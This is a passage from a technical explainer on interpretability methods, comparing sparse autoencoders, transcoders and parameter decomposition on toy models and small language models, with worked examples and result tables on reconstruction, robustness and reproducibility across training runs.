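Korznikov and colleagues tested this claim by giving the probing classifier five latents instead of one. On layer 12 of Gemma, the classifier's accuracy was 0.85 with the fully trained autoencoder and 0.80 with the best restricted version. They consider such gaps too small to support even the weaker claim. But the classifier made about a quarter fewer mistakes with the fully trained autoencoder, and the gap was larger than with one latent. The test also covers only groups of five latents chosen to predict a given concept, so it does not show how well larger groups describe a model. Their stronger objection is that if only groups are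 meaningful, a convincing label for a single latent does not justify editing that latent as if it were a feature.

### Recovering features without a task

The synthetic tests measure how well sparse autoencoders recover the features that are present, not the features that a network uses. No later computation uses the artificial activations, so no task depends on any of the 3,200 features.

Suppose we added a task that depended on 50 of the 3,200 features. The activations and the autoencoder's dictionary would stay the same. If we chose the 50 at random, a dictionary that recovered 8% of all features would contain about four of them, and TopK's would contain about 21. If we chose the 50 rarest, both would probably contain none. Even a dictionary that recovered every feature wouldn't show which 50 the task used.

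#### Rare features that matter

Some features are rare but essential when they occur. A language model might have one that responds to a particular dangerous combination of medicines. If that feature is present on 3 tokens in a million, leaving it out of the dictionary hardly changes the reconstruction error, even if the model would give wrong advice without it. The error depends on the square of a feature's strength, so this feature would need to be about 140 times as strong as one present on 63,000 tokens in a million to affect the error equally.

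The usual scores would not reveal the omission. Interpretability tests sample only from the latents that exist, so a missing latent cannot lower the average score, and ablation tests have the same limitation. The feature may still affect the reconstruction through other latents, but none of them would have the right label.

More data gives the autoencoder more examples of a feature this rare, from about 16 in 5 million tokens to about 1,600 in 500 million. But the feature's share of the error stays the same, so a dictionary with limited room still reduces the error more by splitting a common feature than by adding a rare one.

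Another option is to change the training data. Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were far apart instead of sampling them at random. This raised interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. It also favoured unusually large activations, which a rare feature may not produce. Someone who already suspects a feature exists can collect text that contains it and train an autoencoder or a classifier on that text. This doesn't help with features nobody has thought of.

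The artificial data may exaggerate the problem because it gives every feature a full-strength direction, however rare the feature is. A trained network may not store its rarest features at all, as happened in some of Liu and colleagues' toy models.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point out that Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate the method, and do not reject the method itself. The artificial activations in their study were also unusually crowded, with more interference than the previous section's rough estimate for Gemma-2-2B.

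TopK's near-perfect result under those conditions shows that the activations contained enough information to identify almost all 3,200 directions, even with heavy overlap and many features active together. It also shows that a single-step encoder can be good enough. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka had the same data and well-chosen settings, so their failure must come from how they search for a solution. That gives some reason to expect progress from better designs. With unequal frequencies, TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others at the same explained variance, although it still missed most of them.

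Its success depended partly on favourable data. Because the features were independent, the number active at once was within about 4 or 5 of 20 on two-thirds of samples, which suits a fixed limit of 20 well. The number of features in a passage of real text may vary much more, and nobody knows the average.

On Gemma-2-2B, restricted versions of TopK were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its advantage in the synthetic test is an artefact of the simple data. That inference is weaker than their main result, because if the standard scores cannot establish whether a dictionary has found the true features, a near-tie on them is not evidence that TopK missed those features. TopK was also the best of their four designs on the more realistic synthetic data, where features are correlated and nested.

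An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. Marks and colleagues needed only the latents for gender to correct their profession classifier, and gendered names and pronouns are common in biographies. Frequency bias is least harmful in cases like this, where the relevant feature is common and a person can recognise its latents.

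## Finding parts by what the network needs: parameter decomposition

A standard sparse autoencoder learns whichever latents most reduce its reconstruction error, so common patterns that no later layer uses can displace rare features the network depends on. One remedy is to change what the autoencoder is trained to reproduce.

### Training on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed end-to-end sparse autoencoders. These still describe one layer's activations with a few dictionary directions at a time. But training puts the rebuilt activations into the network, runs the remaining layers and compares the final outputs with the original ones. For a language model, the error is the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities *p* and the new ones *q*:

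D = Σ p log(p/q)

This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Braun and colleagues reported that end-to-end autoencoders explained more of the network's performance than standard ones while using fewer latents in total and fewer at a time, and that they were no harder to interpret.

Training on the output can distinguish networks that have identical activations. For the ten neurons that compute x², an end-to-end autoencoder needs only one latent, which reads the projection of the activations onto (1, 2, 2, …, 2). If we change the output weights so that the network returns x, the latent has to read the first neuron instead.

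However, the output does not determine what the latent writes back. The latent could write x² to the first neuron and zero to the other nine. The output would still be right because the first neuron has an output weight of 1, but in the original network that neuron holds x. An end-to-end dictionary can therefore produce the right output in a way that the network does not.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides evidence of a related problem in transcoders. The researchers used the 67-million-parameter model from the bracket example and trained transcoders on its output to replace all four MLP blocks. During training, some transcoders received the original model's activations, and others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The first kind raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when tested with the type of input used in their training,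 but by 2.9 to 3.5 with the other type. The second kind raised it by as little as 0.32 with their own type of input and by 1.6 to 2.2 with the other. Transcoders that had learned what each block computes should do about equally well with both types, so these seem to have learned partly to compensate for one another's errors.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this by building its parts out of the network's own weights. It writes the weights as a sum of simple parts, few of which are needed on any one input. Any selection of the parts is still a network with the same layers and the same nonlinear functions. (L3D, the gradient method tested on toy models earlier, also looks for directions in weight space, but its parts do not have to add up to the weights.)

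Braun and others introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes how it works and where it fails. Each part is a set of weights as large as the network itself. On each input, the method uses gradients to estimate every part's importance, then runs the network with only the *k* highest-ranked parts. Training adjusts the parts so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original.

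The method recovered the known parts of some toy models, but only within a narrow range of settings. It needs a good value of *k*, which researchers know only for toy models. Storing a hundred parts takes a hundred times the network's memory, and gradient estimates can be badly wrong, as in the softmax example. The learned parts were also about 10% too small.

The stochastic method of Bushnaq and colleagues differs from the earlier method mainly in using rank-one matrices as parts and in replacing the fixed *k* with a learned prediction of how much of each part the network can lose on each input. It tests these predictions by removing random amounts of each part.

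A rank-one matrix is a product *uvᵀ* of two vectors, *u* and *v*. Applied to an activation vector *a*, it gives *u*(*v*·*a*), so it reads the strength of *a* along *v* and writes that amount along *u*. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but 3,840 numbers are enough to describe one rank-one part of it. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

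In the pentagon model, the matrix *W* has two rows and five columns. The decomposition should have five parts, each containing one column of *W* and zeros everywhere else. When feature 1 is absent, the network multiplies column 1 by zero as it encodes the input. When the network computes feature 1's output, removing column 1 leaves only the slightly negative bias, which the ReLU turns into the correct value of 0. The network therefore still works without that part on this input.

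The table compares the two methods on toy models.

| Toy model | Stochastic method | Attribution-based method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10 | One part per feature, with the right direction and almost the right length | One part per feature, about 10% too short |
| The same models with an extra layer that changes nothing | One part per feature, plus 2 or 10 for the extra layer | Failed |
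| 100 functions computed with 50 neurons in one layer | 100 parts for the input weights and one block of 50 for the output weights | 100 parts for each |
| 102 functions computed with 51 neurons in three layers | 102 parts for the input weights and one block of 51 for the output weights | Struggled beyond two layers |

The extra layer tests for feature splitting. It multiplies the activations by the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. A transcoder could describe that layer with a separate latent for every feature, or for ever finer groups of inputs. Weight parts cannot be split this way because they must add up to the layer's weights. Five parts that each passed one pentagon direction through at full strength would add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. The stochastic method found two parts that add up to the identity, both needed on almost every input.

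### How good is the toy evidence?

The models that only store features are good tests because the researchers can compare each part with a known column of *W*. The 100-function model is a weaker test. For each of 100 inputs xᵢ, it has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), using only 50 neurons for the nonlinear step.

The inputs arrive along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. With so many dimensions, 100 rank-one parts can read each input exactly, without interference from the others, which makes these parts easier to find. Working out how 50 neurons serve 100 functions is harder, and for this the stochastic method returns the whole output matrix as one block.

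The block may be the right answer. If the network applies the same linear map to everything the neurons produce, splitting that map by function would describe a division that doesn't exist in the network. But Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure what the correct parts of the output matrix were, so this matrix lacked the known answer that makes a toy model useful. They now think the earlier method's 100 parts were a mistake, partly because the stochastic result reproduces the model's computations more cleanly.

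Bushnaq and colleagues also cite an analysis by Bhagat and others, who argue that this model is probably not computing in superposition at all. If so, success on it is weak evidence that the method works on networks that do. None of the toy models in the table needs more parts than the larger dimension of the matrix, so they do not test cases that need more. Results for the models with two and three layers also varied with the random seed.

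*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. Its toy model had two attention layers with one head each. A special marker appeared twice in each input, the second time at the end, and the model had to repeat the token that followed the first marker. To do this, the first layer adds information to that token's representation showing that it follows the marker. At the final marker, the second layer uses this information to locate the token and copy it.

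The method found one part in each of five matrices and 11 parts in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. It makes sense for that matrix to have more than one part because the model has to distinguish 128 tokens, but nobody knew the right number beforehand.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, in which the model correctly gives the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP block greatly reduced the probability of the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. Two sentences leave most of the model unused, and the researchers warn that training the decomposition can use the unused weights to build computations that the original model never performed. They added a loss designed to discourage this.

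### The adversarial method

Random removal also turned out to be too weak a test for language models. When the researchers behind *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trained a decomposition with random removal alone, a deliberate search could find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the output worse than random. Adversarial parameter decomposition therefore includes such a search in training. It repeats these steps on many batches of text:

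1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a leftover Δ, so that the total exactly equals the original: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.
2. Use a second network to predict the causal importance *g* of every part at every token position. A value of 1 means that the part must stay whole, and 0 means that it can go. The leftover always has g = 0.
3. Give each part a mask *m* between *g* and 1, and multiply the part by it.
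4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from its original output. Do this with random masks and with masks that a search has chosen to make the divergence as large as possible.
5. Adjust the parts and the second network to reduce both divergences and three penalties, which apply to the size of the leftover, the importances and how often each part is important.

The formula for a mask is

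m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* lies between 0 and 1. A part with g = 0.95 can lose at most 5% of its strength, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The search adjusts *r*, so it can only weaken parts to the extent that the predicted importances allow.

Without a penalty on importance, the second network could set every *g* to 1 and the output would always be right. The penalty is the sum of gᵖ over all parts and positions, and *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at *p* = 2, but 0.40 at *p* = 0.4. The penalty therefore becomes more like a count of the parts with nonzero importance.

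The frequency penalty discourages parts that do several jobs. For each part, it is proportional to s·log₂(1 + s), where *s* is the part's total importance in a batch, with each *g* raised to the power *p* before summing. If one part does two unrelated jobs, each at four positions with g = 1, the penalty is 8·log₂9 = 25.4. With a separate part for each job, the total penalty is 2 × 4·log₂5 = 18.6. The importance penalty is 8 in both cases, so it doesn't favor separating the jobs.

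The second network's stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. The masked runs test its predictions, but nobody has explained how it makes them.

Importance in this method also differs from use as defined earlier, because the target is the model's own output, whether right or wrong. An attention head that makes SmolLM3 worse at arithmetic changes that output, so its weights would count as important. A researcher still has to measure performance without an important part to find out whether it helps with a task.

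### Why every combination has to work

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded parts together and check that the output stays the same. A decomposition that amounts to a lookup table can pass it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes one that has a separate part for every training example, chosen to give the right output on that example alone.

The smallest version is a network with a single weight of 2, which outputs 2x for an input x. For 1,000 training inputs, we create 1,000 parts, each equal to 2, and declare part 1 important only on input 1, part 2 only on input 2, and so on. The parts must add up to the original weight, so we include a leftover of −1,998 to bring the total to 2. On every input, the one important part gives the correct output by itself. The decomposition looks extremely sparse, but it replaces one general rule with 1,000 memorised cases.

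The stricter rule requires the output to stay the same whichever unneeded parts we leave in. If part 2 stays in while the network processes input 1, the weight becomes 4 and the output doubles. The lookup table therefore fails this rule, whereas a single part with a weight of 2 passes.

The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the output on input A and another explains it on input B. If extra parts do no harm, the two sets together must work on both inputs. Otherwise, a researcher could explain the model's behaviour on many inputs one at a time and still have no explanation that covers them all.

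Feature splitting is harder under this rule, but still possible. Take the bracket feature from earlier, which gives the activation (1, 0.5) in code and (1, −0.5) in prose, and suppose the next layer reads only the first number. A single part with *v* = (1, 0) can do this. Two parts with the same *u*, and with *v* = (0.5, 1) and *v* = (0.5, −1), add up to the same weights. The first reads 1 in code and 0 in prose, and the second reads 0 in code and 1 in prose. Each can therefore be removed when the other is needed, and the frequency penalty favours the two parts over the single one.

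This split works only because there are no more contexts than dimensions. A third kind of bracket with the activation (1, 0) would need both parts at once. A token with no bracket and the activation (0, 0.5) would also need both, because the parts would give 0.5 and −0.5, and both would have to be kept for the total to be 0. In a real model, such cases may mean that many splits need too many parts at once, but the rule alone does not exclude those splits.

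### The six-unit network again

The invented six-unit network shows what the rule would give in an ideal case, calculated by hand rather than found by training. The network's first layer copies x₁ to one unit, x₂ to two units and x₃ to three, so we can write its weights as three rank-one parts.

| Part | Writes to | Importance when its input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries x₁ | h₁ | 1 |
| Carries x₂ | h₂ and h₃ | ½ |
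| Carries x₃ | h₄, h₅ and h₆ | 0 |

When an input is 0, its part contributes nothing and has an importance of 0.

Weakening the x₃ part changes h₅ and h₆ by the same amount, so they still cancel however much we weaken it. The part is therefore never needed, although ablating h₅ alone did as much damage as ablating h₁. If we made h₅ and h₆ separate parts instead, removing just one would change the output, so both would count as important. The importance penalty therefore favours keeping them in one part.

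The two copies of x₂ also become one part, which the network needs. At strength *m*, this part sets both units to *m* when x₂ is 1. The output stays correct as long as 2*m* is at least 1, so the part's importance is ½ rather than 1. With 20 copies under the same cap, its importance would be 0.05. A researcher who dropped parts with small importances might then discard a feature that the task needs.

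Copies in different layers cannot merge like this, because each rank-one part belongs to a single weight matrix. Suppose one copy of x₂ is in the first layer and another is in the second, and either is enough. The method can keep one at full importance and mark the other as unneeded, or give each an importance of ½. At p = 2, the penalty is 0.5 for sharing and 1 for keeping one copy. By the end of training, at p = 0.4, the penalty is 1.52 for sharing and still 1 for keeping one copy. The final penalty is therefore lower for keeping one copy, but it is the same whichever copy the method keeps.

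The other copy then has an importance of 0, just like the x₃ part, so the importances alone do not distinguish a spare copy from an incidental feature. The importance of the copy that stays can also be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues note that when a network repairs itself, a part can be causally important even though the output does not depend on it. The method tests the first copy while also allowing the second to be removed, but removing only the first copy from the full network would not change the output.

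### Results on a language model

The largest test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is on the four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 had an average importance above one in a million. At each token position, an average of 205 parts had an importance above zero. Splitting the same matrices without regard to the input could take up to 18,432 rank-one parts, all in use at every position.

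Many parts have recognisable roles. One is important on the word "it", another on line breaks, and another on words such as "and" and "but". Two parts, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, make the model attend to recent tokens. Query and key weights together determine which tokens an attention head attends to. The two parts are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, so a part can be important almost everywhere. Both affect several heads at once. A method that treated heads as the basic units would find similar behaviour in several heads, much like the two copies of x₂, whereas parameter decomposition attributes it to one pair of parts.

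The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of parts, without the leftover Δ. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
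| Each part multiplied by *g* | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts add up to nearly the same model, as they should. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, which means the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The reduced model is only as good as the original was after about an eighth of its training. Because the loss is an average over all positions, the reduced model could also fail completely on a rare feature with little effect on the loss.

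The decomposition was less sensitive than the transcoders to a change in test conditions. Replacing the MLP blocks with it raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42, whether or not each block received the errors from earlier blocks. The best transcoders raised the loss by less than this under the conditions they were trained for, but by much more under the others.

To test for feature splitting, the researchers varied the number of available parts from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed. This count includes only parts active at least once in a million tokens, a different cutoff from the one that gives 10,000. The steady count is good evidence that the method does not keep splitting parts just because more are available, but it does not show that these are the right parts, because a method could find a different set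 of the same size each time.

Only 2.7% of parts in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents in a similar test on transcoders. This comparison is weaker evidence than the steady count, because parts from different decompositions generally match poorly, and a part with no close match cannot have two.

### How much robustness is enough?

The trained decomposition only partly satisfies the all-combinations rule. After training, the researchers ran new searches for harmful masks, with different step limits.

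| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of roughly 8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform guess, although the search has changed only what the importances allow.

The researchers argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input does not need still add a little interference. Suppose 400 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their total is typically about 0.2 in size because most of the contributions cancel. If a search removes the negative ones, the remaining 200 or so add up to about 2. This changes the output greatly, but it would be strange to conclude that the input needs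 all 400 circuits.

The argument is sound, but it probably does not explain all of the collapse in the table. To stop the search from exploiting the noise on a single text, the researchers made it use the same masks for a batch of 128 texts, but the output still collapsed. The search had nearly 39,000 parts to adjust, so it may still have fitted some noise, but systematic faults in the decomposition are also likely. The researchers list the lack of robustness as a limitation and think much better results are possible.

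They suggest judging robustness by the changes people want to make. For example, someone who removes the parts important for biology needs the model to behave normally on other subjects, and is unlikely to stumble on the worst possible combination. This standard is reasonable for editing but less adequate for deciding which features are incidental. An importance of 0 implies that a part does not matter, but the bracket example showed that some of these parts do matter in combination.

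### Do different runs find the same parts?

If a network has one correct set of parts, training the decomposition again with another random seed should find much the same set. The researchers trained five decompositions. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, and they averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

| What they compared | Average best cosine similarity |
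|---|---|
| Parts: direction written (*u*) | 0.48 |
| Parts: direction read (*v*) | 0.52 |
| Parts: whole rank-one matrix | 0.28 |
| Whole rank-one matrices before training | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.44 |

The agreement is far above chance but low. The figure for whole matrices is lower than the other two because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their *u* and *v* directions, so both have to match.

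Training on activations gives much more repeatable results than training on the output, even for transcoders. The output constrains the result less, because many internal descriptions can produce the same output. Repeatable latents can still be incidental, though, so the activation-trained ones are not necessarily more faithful to the computation.

The researchers are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions instead of one true set of parts. Some differences between runs are harmless. In the toy model with the extra layer, any two perpendicular directions give two parts that add up to the identity matrix, so different runs can produce different pairs that describe the same function.

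Grouping parts that are needed together should remove differences of this kind, because each pair adds up to the same matrix. In the language model, grouping raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers did not tune the grouping carefully, and it cannot link parts that work at different token positions, so a better version might raise the similarity further.
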